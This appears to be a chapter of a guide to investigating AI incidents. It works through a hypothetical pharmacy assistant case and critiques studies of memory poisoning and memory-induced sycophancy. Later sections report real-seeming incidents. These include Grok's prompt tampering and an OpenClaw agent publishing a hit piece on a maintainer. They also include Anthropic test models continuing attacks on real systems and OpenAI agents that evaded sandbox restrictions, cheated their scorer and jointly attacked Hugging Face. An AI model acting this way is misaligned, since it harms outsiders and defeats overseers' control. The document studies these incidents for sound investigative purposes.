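The undecided category is worth copying. If a replay with a new prompt still produces harm, the investigator should check that the model followed the new prompt before ruling out the old one as the cause.

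Three runs are too few to support a finding, though. If an agent would succeed in 30% of reruns with no edit at all, a useless edit would still pass as validated, with at least two successes in three runs, about 22% of the time. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses an even more lenient rule. It tries up to three replacements for each step and calls the step causally responsible if any of them leads to success. Under the same assumption, a step that had nothing to do with the failure would qualify about 66% of the time. The obvious protection against both errors is to do the same number of reruns without an edit.

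Bonagiri and colleagues turned 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) into successes. On three of their four benchmarks, however, they had a language model predict or grade the outcome instead of running the repaired agent. On one of these three, a set of medical questions that an agent answered by browsing the web, they reported repairing 44.5% of failures, but a manual check of 30 repairs lowered the estimate to 38.4%. The program that wrote the repairs could also see the correct answer. When they withheld it, the success rate of proposed repairs fell by 6 percentage points on the medical questions and by 21 on another set of web-search questions.

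Each successful repair cost Ma and colleagues about 5 to 15 cents, and the whole project, including extra experiments, cost about $130 in model fees. The price per repair is low partly because they tried each change only a few times, and it leaves out the engineering work. They could not use the failure logs that earlier studies had published, because message logs alone are not enough to restore an agent's state. They had to run the tasks again and add code that saves checkpoints, which they describe as considerable work.

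Rerunning the system has so far added little to the accuracy of automated investigators. Chen and colleagues measured a gain of three percentage points when the investigator knew the right answer to the task. Without that answer, which is more realistic, the share of correctly identified steps rose only from 26.1% to 27.6%. Their investigator first read the log, then reran the system to check steps it already suspected, looking only a few steps ahead each time. It could rule out a bad suspicion but had little chance of finding a cause it had overlooked. The eight conditions in Ruth's case avoid this problem by testing every combination of the three components, including those nobody suspects, but they can't reveal a component that the pharmacy left off the list.

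Ma and colleagues also found that several edits could each repair the same failed run, so a successful repair does not identify a unique cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed the methods that rerun agents from an intermediate point and found none that reported how closely its unedited replays matched the original runs. A company that offers the pharmacy a replay as proof should be able to say how closely its unedited replays matched the original run, how many replays it ran in each condition, and exactly what it substituted for each component.

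## Testing what stored memory contributed

In the replays of Ruth's conversation, emptying her memory lowered the rate of harmful answers from 30% to 3%. The memory clearly contributed, but it may hold a hundred entries, and the pharmacy doesn't yet know which one caused the harmful answers or how it got there.

### Four kinds of memory and four tests

Saved facts are short notes about one user, such as Ruth's "takes no regular medicines". Retrieved past chats are passages from old conversations that the software looks up for each new question, as ChatGPT has done since its April 2025 upgrade. A shared document store holds files that any user's request can draw on, such as the pharmacy's leaflets. An agent's own notes are files it writes during one task and reads in a later one.

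An investigator can replay the incident with an empty memory to see whether memory contributed at all. Replaying it with the memory as it stood on earlier dates shows when the memory became dangerous, and removing one entry at a time shows which entry was responsible. Keeping the memory and swapping the model shows whether the same memory also leads to harm with another model. The pharmacy has already run this last test, and most of the harm occurred only when Ruth's memory was combined with the new model.

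| Kind of memory | Whom it affects | Most useful test | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved facts | One user | Remove one entry at a time | Another note may repeat the deleted fact |
| Retrieved past chats | One user | Restore an earlier date, or edit the retrieved passages directly | When one chat is gone, the search brings in another |
| Shared document store | Everyone who uses the product | Ask from a new account, then remove documents | Agents may have copied the document's content into later entries |
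| Agent's own notes | That agent's later tasks | Restore the notes folder to an earlier date | Many harmless notes can have a joint effect |

To test what stored memory contributed, the investigator should empty the memory but keep the memory software running, because the software can affect behavior even when it holds nothing. *TAME* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents for safety, privacy, fairness and similar qualities as their memories filled up with ordinary tasks. On the science tests, GPT-5.2 scored 0.607 without any memory software, 0.813 with an empty memory system called ReasoningBank, and 0.798 after 1,400 science problems with that system. The 20-point gain over no memory software appeared before anything was stored, and the full store did slightly worse than the empty one. Comparing the full store only with the agent that had no memory software would suggest that stored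 memories had made the agent much safer.

The person or program grading the answers should not see the memory. *PersistBench* (2026) gave five models 200 questions designed to bring out sycophancy, with and without the user's stored beliefs. Sycophancy fell substantially without memory, but about 30% of answers still failed. The language model that graded them saw the stored beliefs in both conditions, so it may have failed some answers for agreeing with a belief that the answering model never received. The pharmacist who grades the replays needs to see only Ruth's question and the answer.

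Restoring an agent's memory from earlier dates shows what the memory contributed only if each version gets the same questions. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave an email agent 1,867 messages from an Enron employee's mailbox, covering the months before the energy company collapsed. Unsafe replies accumulated both for the agent with memory and for one without it, because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive. The researchers therefore rebuilt the memory as it stood after every 200 messages and put the same 40 questions to each version, without saving the answers to memory.

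The pharmacy can do this with monthly backups of Ruth's stored memory. If her question gets a harmful answer with every backup made since the old note was saved, but rarely with earlier ones, the note is the likely source.

### A planted document mistaken for a bad model

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Misattribution Gap*, studied harm they knew came from memory and asked whether common ways of reading logs would identify memory as the cause. They built a pipeline of three agents that collect data, analyse it and write a report for a company's board. All three draw on one store of 90 ordinary documents, and each fetches the three that best match its query. Between sessions, the software writes the agents' output back into the store.

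The researchers then added one planted document, which led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that data-protection rules barred from such reports. They tested 70 such documents, one at a time. Most passed the safety filters, including a filter trained to catch planted memories. For the attribution test, the researchers applied the three log-reading methods from the Who&When study to the logs of 64 cases with confirmed harm.

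| Reading method | Answers in the 64 cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 32 "memory", 32 "model" | 50% |
| Binary search | 64 "model" | 0% |
| Step by step | 64 "ambiguous" | 0% |

A company that trusted the second result would retrain the model and leave the document in place, and the harm would come back. Ahad and colleagues call this the Misattribution Gap. They write in their abstract that the attribution system confidently attributed the harm to the model in all 64 cases, but only one of the three methods did that.

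The scores are also hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues built these methods to name the agent and the step responsible for a failed task, not to decide between a model and its memory. All 64 cases had the same true answer, so a program that always answered "memory" would have scored 100%, and the first method's even split is what a coin toss would give. The paper reports a probability of 5 × 10⁻²² that the second method's failure was chance. That figure is (1 − 0.535)⁶⁴, the chance that a method that is normally right 53.5% of the time would miss all 64 cases. The 53.5% is the earlier success rate at naming an agent, so it has little bearing here.

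"Confirmed harm" also depends heavily on a language model judge. Across the experiments, a plain text search found a forbidden identifier in about 19% of outputs, while the judge found one in about 88%. Ahad and colleagues attribute the gap to outputs that convey the identifier without using the literal field name.

Memory tampering also happens outside the laboratory. The paper cites a Microsoft report from February 2026 that found 31 companies manipulating the memory of AI assistants. It later describes the same 31 as stuck in a loop of pointless retraining, but its earlier description of the report doesn't support that. It is unknown how often companies retrain a model when they should have cleaned its memory.

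### Finding the entry by removing it

Ahad and colleagues propose a method that ignores what the documents look like and tests what happens without them. It has five steps:

1. Run the system three times with the full memory. If harm appears in fewer than two runs, stop, because there is no stable harm to explain.
2. Rank the entries by how often the agents retrieve them.
3. Remove the top entry, leave the others in place and run the system three times.
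4. If harm now appears in fewer than two runs, name that entry as the cause. Otherwise put it back and remove the next one.
5. If no single removal stops the harm, report that the method found no cause.

The researchers tried this on 25 attacks. In one, the harm did not recur at step 1. The method found the planted document in 21 of the other 24 (87.5%). All three misses involved patient records and one model, gpt-oss-20b, which kept including patient identifiers after the document was gone. The researchers attribute this to clinical vocabulary that had built up in the store from the agents' earlier outputs.

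The method also identified no memory entry as a cause in 14 scenarios without an attack. With so few scenarios, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 19%, since a method with that rate would produce no false alarms in 14 scenarios about 5% of the time. These scenarios are also an easy test, because a harmless scenario normally ends at step 1, where the method can't identify any entry as a cause. A harder test would be a system whose harmful behavior comes from the model and not from memory.

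The result came from the sixth run of the experiment. Between runs, the researchers changed the number of trials and replaced a troublesome document, and they stopped when they had met all their targets. The last run found 84% of the 25 attacks. Earlier runs found 76% to 84%, and two of them produced a false alarm. The attacks reused eight planted documents across three models, so they amount to fewer than 25 independent tests.

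Three runs per step are enough only when the harm is nearly certain to occur. At Ruth's rate of 30%, the method would usually stop at step 1, having found no harm to explain. The method can also blame the wrong entry. If the harm occurs in 90% of runs, removing an unrelated entry will appear to stop it 2.8% of the time. With ten unrelated entries ahead of the one responsible, there is about a 25% chance of wrongly identifying one of them first. Running a fresh batch of replays without the identified entry helps catch this error and takes little work.

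The number of runs also grows with the size of the memory. With 90 background documents, one planted document and five runs per removal, a full scan takes up to 91 × 5 = 455 runs. Repeated halving takes far fewer. The investigator removes half the entries and reruns the system. If the harm stops, the cause is in the removed half; otherwise, it is in the half that remains. The investigator then restores the removed entries and repeats the test, this time removing only half of the entries that could still contain the cause. Seven rounds narrow 91 entries to one, so at five runs per round the search takes 35 runs.

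Five runs per round would be too few for Ruth, because at a harmful-answer rate of 30%, all five would be harmless about 17% of the time even with the cause still present. If the investigator used 26 runs per round and counted the harm as persisting when at least four answers were harmful, they would reach the wrong conclusion in fewer than 3% of rounds. If her memory also has 91 entries, halving would take 182 runs and a full scan would take 2,366.

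Halving the memory store to find a harmful entry assumes that only one entry is responsible. If two entries can each cause the harm alone, it continues after the half containing one of them is removed, and the search may end at a harmless entry. Removing entries one at a time fails in the same case. If the harm requires two entries together, halving finds only one of them. Removing half the store also changes what the system retrieves, because entries that previously ranked too low move up, and one of them could cause or prevent harm. *MemAudit* (2026), which combines causal tests with a search for structurally unusual entries, warns that densely planted material may evade repair and that overly aggressive use could delete unusual but harmless memories.

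A retrieval log can shorten the search more than either plan. In the three-agent pipeline, at most nine documents reach the agents in a session, so testing only those takes at most 45 runs. The investigator still has to check which document is retrieved in place of each one removed.

### What an audit of the model can detect

Ahad and colleagues go further and offer a proof that auditing the model can never distinguish a memory attack from a faulty model. They compare two systems. In the first, a sound model reads the planted document. In the second, harmless text replaces that document in the search results, but training has made the model include identifiers as often as the first model does. Because the outputs match and the safety filters pass everything, Ahad and colleagues conclude that an auditor cannot tell the systems apart.

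This holds for an auditor who can neither inspect nor alter the memory. The model developer would be in that position if the pharmacy sent it Ruth's transcript but not the memory store. But the session log, as the paper defines it, includes the text the agents retrieved, which differs between the two systems. The proof treats this difference as invisible because the filters pass both texts, though a person could read them. An auditor who can empty the memory has an even easier test, because doing so stops the harm in the first system but not in the second. The removal method relies on the same difference.

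In 59 of 65 cases, gpt-oss-20b's written reasoning cited the planted document as the reason for including the identifier. The filters missed this because they checked only the finished report. A document cited in the reasoning is an obvious first candidate for removal, though the other six cases had no such citation.

The researchers also gave the same documents to five models from different developers. On average, the share of outputs with a forbidden identifier rose by 51 to 69 percentage points, depending on the model. Because unrelated models all failed with the same memory, a fault in one model's training is an unlikely explanation. Still, all five may tend to treat anything in the store as a rule, and a model without that weakness might ignore the documents. The five models had between 7 and 20 billion weights, probably far fewer than the largest commercial models, and the experiment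 doesn't show how those would respond.

### Harm from ordinary memory

Nobody planted Ruth's note, and most memory problems a pharmacy meets will probably be like hers. Al-Tawaha and colleagues studied this kind of harm in simulated office assistants for a medical practice and a university registrar, and in the Enron mailboxes. They describe three ways it arises. Information from one person's file can turn up in a reply to someone else. An outdated fact can override a newer one, as when an assistant used an old postcode from memory although the current email contained the correction. Software can also merge several entries into a claim that none of them supports.

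The study compared eight memory designs. As memory grew in the two simulated offices, the rate of memory-related violations rose to roughly 30% to 50% of questions for designs that searched widely through old material, but mostly stayed between 10% and 20% for one that favoured recent material. Most of the increase remained after the stored messages were shuffled, so the amount of content seems to matter more than its order. Part of the testing used questions on which some design had already failed, so these figures don't estimate how often a customer would encounter the problem.

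The labels are a bigger weakness. A case counted as memory-induced if the answer with memory was unsafe, the matching answer without memory was safe, and the unsafe content could be traced to a retrieved entry. A human annotator agreed with only 81 of the 161 cases that the automated procedure labelled this way. The researchers therefore treat their rates as upper limits, but argue that the errors don't depend on the amount of memory and so can't create the upward trend. Their own audit casts some doubt on this argument, because the automated judge wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe answers written without memory (35 of 772) and 16.5% of safe answers written with it (112 of 678). Its error rate may also rise as the amount of memory grows.

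Their second experiment used fake passwords that a program could search for, so it needed no judge. Coding agents had a note of their own whose description of a routine task led them to expose the passwords. The researchers surrounded this note with up to 20,000 tokens (words or word fragments) of unrelated, harmless notes. Exposure rose with the amount of harmless material in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 10% (two of 20 tasks) on one platform and reached 30% (six of 20) on the other. Removing the harmless notes one at a time would probably have shown no effect, so the investigator should also remove an agent's own notes in bulk.

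Memory can also make a model more inclined to agree with the user. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) calls this memory-induced sycophancy and traces it to over-reliance on the user's past statements. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), simulated users expressed a misconception in earlier chats, and models later answered questions for which relying on that misconception would give a wrong answer. Across three memory systems and five models, sycophancy was higher when the model received memories extracted from the old chats than when it received the chats, and the extraction step caused much of the increase.

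That suggests one more replay for Ruth, in which the model reads the original conversation from two years ago instead of the note. Suppose she wrote that she wasn't taking anything regularly "at the moment", and the note left out those last three words, which showed that this could change. If the model does less harm when it reads the original conversation, the pharmacy should examine the software that writes the notes.

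Researchers disagree about whether ordinary memory makes agents less safe in general. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that a coding agent's refusal rate fell by 45% after it had accumulated experience, with no attacker involved. Ahad and colleagues cite *TAME* for the same kind of decline and call it the "TAME effect". But in their own runs with clean memory, the share of outputs free of forbidden identifiers rose, on average, to about 1.14 times its starting value. They also write that the planted document degraded safety 5.6 times beyond benign accumulation, but 5.6 is the ratio between the clean and planted conditions, and average safety did not decline in the clean condition.

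The results in *TAME* are mixed. Cheng and colleagues ran three standard memory systems with two models on four kinds of task, for a total of 24 combinations. The trustworthiness score was lower with the final memory store than with the empty one in 18 combinations and higher in six. It fell in all six combinations for mathematics but in only three of six for science, and several of the changes were tiny. The abstract describes an overall decline, while the text more carefully describes a drift that depends on the domain.

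The two studies also measured different things. *TAME* had agents store strategies that had helped them solve problems, then tested the agents on a broad set of safety questions. The other study had smaller models store their own reports, then tested for one kind of privacy breach. Both results can be right, but neither predicts how two years of customer notes will affect a pharmacy's assistant.

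### When summaries merge entries

All these tests become harder to interpret once memory software has combined entries. Al-Tawaha and colleagues give the example of two accurate, authorised emails, one telling an employee that he would receive £15,000 in severance pay and the other telling a colleague that she would receive £25,000. The memory software condensed them into a range of £15,000 to £25,000 for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, a promise that neither email contained.

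An investigator who deletes one of the emails and reruns the question will see no change, because the summary is still there, and may wrongly conclude that the email played no part. Deleting the summary stops the harm, but the software may write the same summary again from the emails. A removal test shows only the effect of the entry removed, so tracing the answer to the summary does not identify the emails that produced it.

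Summaries also tend to lose the date and source of each fact. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) prints the instructions for one memory system, in which a model has to combine old and new information about a user's personality in at most 20 sentences. The instructions don't require the model to record which conversation a trait came from or when it took place. If Ruth's memory worked like this, "takes no regular medicines" could remain in a sentence about a healthy customer who dislikes fuss, and nobody could tell that this fact was two years old.

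A statement can also gain authority when its source changes. Ahad and colleagues point out that when a summary includes content from an outside document, the software may label the summary as internal. In their survey of self-evolving agents, Chen and colleagues describe how an observation can become evidence, then an instruction, then a rule that governs tools. They found little research on repairing memory entries derived from a bad one.

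Labels help only if they stay with the content. In one of the Misattribution Gap experiments, an existing security tool labeled outside documents as external but kept the label with the session. The label was gone by the next session in 101 of 110 cases. Storing it in the database alongside the document preserved it in all 110, although later summarization could still remove it.

If the pharmacy has a record of which entries came from which, it can remove the old note and everything derived from it. Otherwise it has to rebuild the memory from a backup made before the note existed, feeding in the later conversations except the one that produced the note, and then ask Ruth's question again. Because the summarising model also varies from run to run, one rebuild could differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the note. The pharmacy should therefore make several rebuilds without the note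 and several with it, and compare the two groups. Rebuilding requires the old conversations. If they were deleted when the retention period ended, the pharmacy can still show that the summary caused harm, but it may never learn which conversation introduced the error.

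## Separating the integrator's setup from user manipulation

With the new model and Ruth's memory in place, replacing the pharmacy's system prompt with a plain one lowered the rate of harmful answers from 30% to 6%. The developer can cite that result to argue that the pharmacy misconfigured a sound model. The pharmacy may reply that customers sometimes talk an assistant into bad advice and that no prompt can stop them all. An investigator can test both claims on the copy of the system already built for the replays.

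### Five questions and the test for each

| Question | Deciding test | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Did the prompt call for the behavior? | Remove the suspect line and keep everything else | A line can contribute to harm without mentioning it |
| Did permissions make the harm possible? | Replay with the product's default permissions | The model may make the same mistake but be unable to act on it |
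| Did the user seek the behavior? | Reword the request neutrally, keeping its facts and its goal | Rewording can drop a fact that mattered |
| Did a third party plant instructions? | Replace the outside text with text that has the same information and length but no commands | Ordinary text can sway a model too |
| Would an ordinary request have produced it? | Send many ordinary requests through the unchanged setup | Rare harm takes thousands of requests to find |

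The pharmacy's line about reassurance doesn't mention ibuprofen, so it did not directly call for the harmful answer. A rough check is whether a careful new employee given the same instruction would have answered the same way. That employee would have asked Ruth what her heart tablets were and then kindly said no. The line may still have contributed, and testing the system with only that line removed would show how much.

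Without permission to fill the basket, the assistant would probably have given the same advice, and Ruth may have had ibuprofen at home. The permission made the harm a little easier in her case. Permissions matter far more when an agent can publish, make payments or connect to other computers.

Neutral rewording removes pressure, role play, false claims and odd formatting. Ruth's message contains none of these. If the pharmacy rewords her question in five ways and still gets a harmful answer about 30% of the time, her wording didn't cause the harm. If the rate falls sharply, the wording mattered, but that doesn't show manipulation, which also requires intent. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere in the record, such as a series of attempts in which the user changes only how the request is disguised after each refusal.

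A setup can also be what makes a manipulation work. Suppose another customer, Karl, falsely says he is a pharmacist, and the assistant sells him six packets of a painkiller when the limit is two. The pharmacy's prompt contains the line "trust customers who are health professionals". With invented figures, the replays show how often the assistant exceeds the limit:

| | Karl makes no claim | Karl claims to be a pharmacist |
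|---|---|---|
| Line removed | 0% | 3% |
| Line present | 1% | 45% |

The claim adds 3 points without the line and 44 points with it, so 41 points come from combining the two. Karl manipulated the assistant, but the pharmacy had written the line that let him, and anyone who writes such a line should expect false claims. If the claim had also worked 45% of the time without the line, the weakness would have been in the model.

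The test for planted instructions can also rule them out as the cause. If the harm continues after the commands are removed, they didn't cause it, even though they appear in the record. But the lack of a hidden command doesn't rule out outside material, such as the article forwarded to the university laboratory's agent, which contained none.

### Grok in May and July 2025

Two failures of xAI's chatbot Grok show how useful the last question can be. The first is the May 2025 case mentioned earlier, in which Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa on the social network X. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that it did so when someone asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary, and 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports a similar reply to a baseball podcast that had asked about another player.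 People who ask about baseball are not trying to get a chatbot to talk about South Africa, so user manipulation is a very poor explanation.

xAI's statement fits this evidence. It said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The prompt therefore called for the behavior in the plainest sense. According to Platformer, the talk stopped within a few hours. xAI also began to publish Grok's prompts, as IT-Online reports, which lets outsiders check the wording but not which version was live at a given minute.

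The explanation may not cover everything that went wrong that week. Grok had also questioned the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the same prompt change was responsible. A later letter from US lawmakers, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), treats the Holocaust comments as part of the same incident. Even after finding one bad change, investigators need to test each fault separately, because that change may not have caused them all.

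After Grok posted antisemitic messages in July, Elon Musk, who founded xAI, first wrote that it had been too compliant with user prompts and too eager to please and be manipulated. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes a different account that xAI gave a few days later. According to xAI, an update to code that runs before the model brought back outdated instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, and these changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day. xAI said that the language model itself was not involved.

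Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* prints some of Grok's instructions. One described Grok as not afraid to offend politically correct people. Another was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "reflect that in your response".

The second instruction largely reconciles the two accounts. Grok was compliant with users because its setup told it to match them. Some users may have tried to provoke it, but a user who posted something extremist and got an extremist reply had not necessarily tricked it. Musk's remark suggests that the incident came from user behavior and the model's character, which would lead engineers to retrain the model, while the later account would lead them to check the code that assembled the prompt. The later account is the better explanation because it gives a time, a mechanism and the wording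 involved, though it is still the company's account of its own fault.

This explanation probably understates the model's part. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that he wasn't surprised, because developers first train such models on unfiltered online text. On his view, the instructions encouraged something already in the model. An investigator could test this by giving the same instructions and posts to several models. If some of them answered rudely but without antisemitism, xAI's model contributed as well. The investigator could then replay the posts without the outdated instructions to measure the setup's part, and send neutral posts with those instructions in place to measure the users' part.

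The dates are also consistent with other contributing causes. In their letter, the lawmakers ask about a version of Grok released on July 4, three days before the update that xAI blamed, and NPR reports that xAI removed a directive from the prompt on July 8. If the posts stopped after both that removal and the shutdown of the faulty code, timing alone could not separate the effects of the two changes.

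A related fault in Grok 4 involved outside content. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the model had no surname, so when asked for one it searched the web and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". The user's question was harmless, and nobody had hidden a command in the meme, so this wasn't a prompt injection. xAI changed the prompts in response, which may well have worked, but a successful fix wouldn't show that the old prompts were the source of the name.

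### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib. Willison (2026) describes the public part of the dispute, in which the agent proposed a minor improvement to the code, Shambaugh closed the proposal, and the agent replied with a link to the post, which accused him of prejudice.

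The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. They had built the agent on OpenClaw, software for running autonomous agents, and so were both its integrator and its only regular user. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series on Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, includes the operator's statement and the agent's instructions. The pull request, the attack and the agent's later apology are public, but almost all the evidence about the instructions comes from the operator, whose identity nobody has confirmed.

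The instructions are in a file named SOUL.md. It calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and tells it to have strong opinions, support free speech, and not let humans or AI bully or intimidate it. It also tells the agent not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, and adds that everything else is fair game. No line tells the agent to attack anyone, and one fairly clearly forbids it. Shambaugh finds the file remarkable because it is so tame, and points out that it contains none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training.

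Permissions are a stronger candidate. The operator had told the agent to blog frequently about its work and to handle responses itself, and usually replied "you respond, dont ask me" when it reported a comment. The agent could publish without anyone reading the post first. If posts had required approval, this one would have waited as a draft, whoever or whatever prompted it. Permission to publish without review was therefore a but-for cause of the publication, unless the operator would have approved the draft.

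It is harder to establish whether the operator sought the attack. The operator denies ordering it or reviewing it before it appeared. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. His evidence that the agent acted on its own is 59 hours of unbroken activity, posts that came too quickly for a person to have researched and written them, and a clear difference between the agent's writing style and the operator's. His reasons for doubt are that the operator waited six days to come forward, gave only a half-hearted apology and could have made up the file. The only activity logs are of the agent's actions on GitHub, the site that hosts the code.

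These odds are the judgment of one person, who was the target. He lists the evidence for the explanations he thinks unlikely, but some of it shows only that an AI wrote the post. We can't infer much from that about whether someone asked it to, because an operator who typed a one-sentence request would have gotten the same fast, machine-written post.

An investigator could narrow this down with a replay, giving a copy of the agent the same history and the same rejection under three conditions: the published SOUL.md, the default OpenClaw file, and the published SOUL.md plus a request to criticise Shambaugh. If the published file often led to an attack and the default file rarely did, the operator's setup would be enough to explain what happened. If attacks appeared only with the added request, the operator's denial would look doubtful. The replay would also need the right model, but the operator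 had rotated between models from several providers so that no single company had the full picture. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports this rotation.

SOUL.md also serves as both system prompt and memory, because it includes an instruction for the agent to read and update the file in every session. The operator doesn't know when the line about not standing down, or the one about free speech, was added or changed. If the operator wrote them, the cause is a careless setup. If the agent added them after spending time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the cause is closer to the memory problems in the previous section, and outside content may have contributed. Dated copies of the file would show when each line appeared and perhaps who wrote it. The agent later posted its own copy, which matches the operator's except for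 some missing lines at the end, but that copy doesn't include the file's history.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

In the summer of 2026, several organisations found that models in safety tests had acted against real companies and people. In these cases the tester was the integrator, since it wrote the prompt, supplied the tools and decided what the model could reach. No customer was present to manipulate the model, so misconfiguration was unusually likely to be the whole explanation.

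Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but it had a live connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the environment. The models treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise.

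Anthropic found this in a review of old transcripts that it began on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. The review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. By July 24, Anthropic had identified three incidents, in six runs that affected three organisations. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything. Six in 141,006 is about one run in 23,500. Calculating how often a model carries on after it has reached a real system would instead require dividing by the number of runs that reached one.

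Anthropic judges the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment. A harness is roughly what this reference calls scaffolding, and alignment is the model's tendency to act as its developers intend. The evidence on the first two questions supports this judgment. The prompt asked for an attack, gave a false description of the surroundings and set no limits on where to look. Without the connection, no outsider would have been harmed.

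The models differed, however, once there were signs that the targets were real:

| Model | Runs | What its written reasoning showed | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It eventually recognised in every run that the system was real | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation | Continued |
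| Internal research model | 1 | It concluded that the target was real | Stopped |

Mythos 5 gave two reasons for concluding that someone had staged its environment. It did not recognise the authorities that vouched for the security of its connections, and it took the date, 2026, as proof. Both were factual mistakes that a better prompt might have prevented. Factual error is a weaker excuse for Opus 4.7, because it had already worked out that the system was real. In two of its four runs, it still reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

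Only the newest model stopped, and Anthropic cautiously suggests that more advanced models may respond better. It also says that this was not a controlled comparison, and the numbers are very small. If all the models were equally likely to stop, and exactly one of the five runs by Opus 4.7 and the internal model ended that way, there would be a one in five chance that it was the internal model's run. The scenarios also differed. A fair comparison would put each model in the same scenario, at the moment when the first evidence of a real target appears.

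Anthropic thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly specified which systems were in scope, but it reports no replay to support this judgment. It concedes that Mythos 5's conduct fell short of what the company wants, whatever the model believed. It also said it was discussing an outside review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

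A shorter account of the incidents leaves out most of this. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a software-written entry in an online incident monitor, attributes the unauthorised access to misconfigured test environments. Anyone counting causes from such labels would put a model that stopped in the same category as one that carried on.

Irregular has promised a white paper, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems in tests before release. Such incidents at several companies suggest that their test environments were often too open. They could equally mean that the companies' models share a tendency, so each case needs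 its own answers to the five questions.

### OpenAI, METR and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The safeguards were deliberately weaker than in OpenAI's products, as in Anthropic's tests. But unlike in Anthropic's tests, the prompt told each agent to use one specific weakness in a practice program and warned that other approaches would fail. OpenAI had also tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another, but they got around both barriers.

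OpenAI's technical report calls this misaligned behavior. To trace it, the company used its tools to review the written reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of training and test runs. It found that cheating had increased during the training runs for the main model, and that in one of them the model had increasingly probed parts of its environment it was not supposed to touch. Training had sometimes rewarded such behavior because the cheating produced a correct result.

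One early case is strong evidence against blaming the security test. On May 8, two months before the attack, an agent doing ordinary office work tried to get around the restriction on its internet access. It had to fill in a spreadsheet with data from links it could not open. This is the kind of evidence needed to answer the fifth question, and it suggests that the tendency was already present when OpenAI gave the model a hacking task.

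The test still mattered. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. So an unsolved task was

(0.93 ÷ 198) / (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Impossible tasks are a fault in the setup, and this ratio is good evidence that they contributed. It doesn't separate difficulty from time, because agents also worked longer on hard tasks and OpenAI found that longer work made them more likely to join the board.

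OpenAI also ran something close to a default-setup test. After the incident, it built an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks systems outside its task. When OpenAI replaced the test scaffolding and system prompt with those of its products, the rate fell to less than 1% of the baseline. This result would support the claim that a better setup could have prevented the attack.

The result calls for some caution because OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary and calls the product Codex in one passage and ChatGPT in another. The comparison changed the scaffolding and the prompt together, so it can't show which of them helped. The reported figure, less than 1% of the baseline, gives little information about the remaining risk unless one knows the baseline. OpenAI also deactivated the main model after the incident, so the experiment may have used a different one. Even an accurate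 result would not show that the setup created the tendency. For example, OpenAI told Codex not to mention goblins, but the habit of mentioning them came from training.

The independent review could not settle this either. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI. Two of the reviewers worked for METR, and the third, from Redwood Research, was on contract to METR. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

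The instructions were clear about what each agent should do, which counts against "misconfiguration". The agents recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and joined anyway. Messages on the board worked somewhat like planted instructions, since agents took assignments from other agents. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 25 gave an assignment or a division of labour among their reasons. But 97 wanted information about the program that would score them, so most had a motive of their own.

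That motive rested on a mistake about the setup. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks, but they kept looking for a way to fool the scorer because they wrongly believed it would read their transcripts and disqualify them. Anthropic's models also acted on a false belief about a test, but theirs made the action look permitted, whereas OpenAI's agents already knew they were cheating. A clearer description of the environment might have prevented both incidents.

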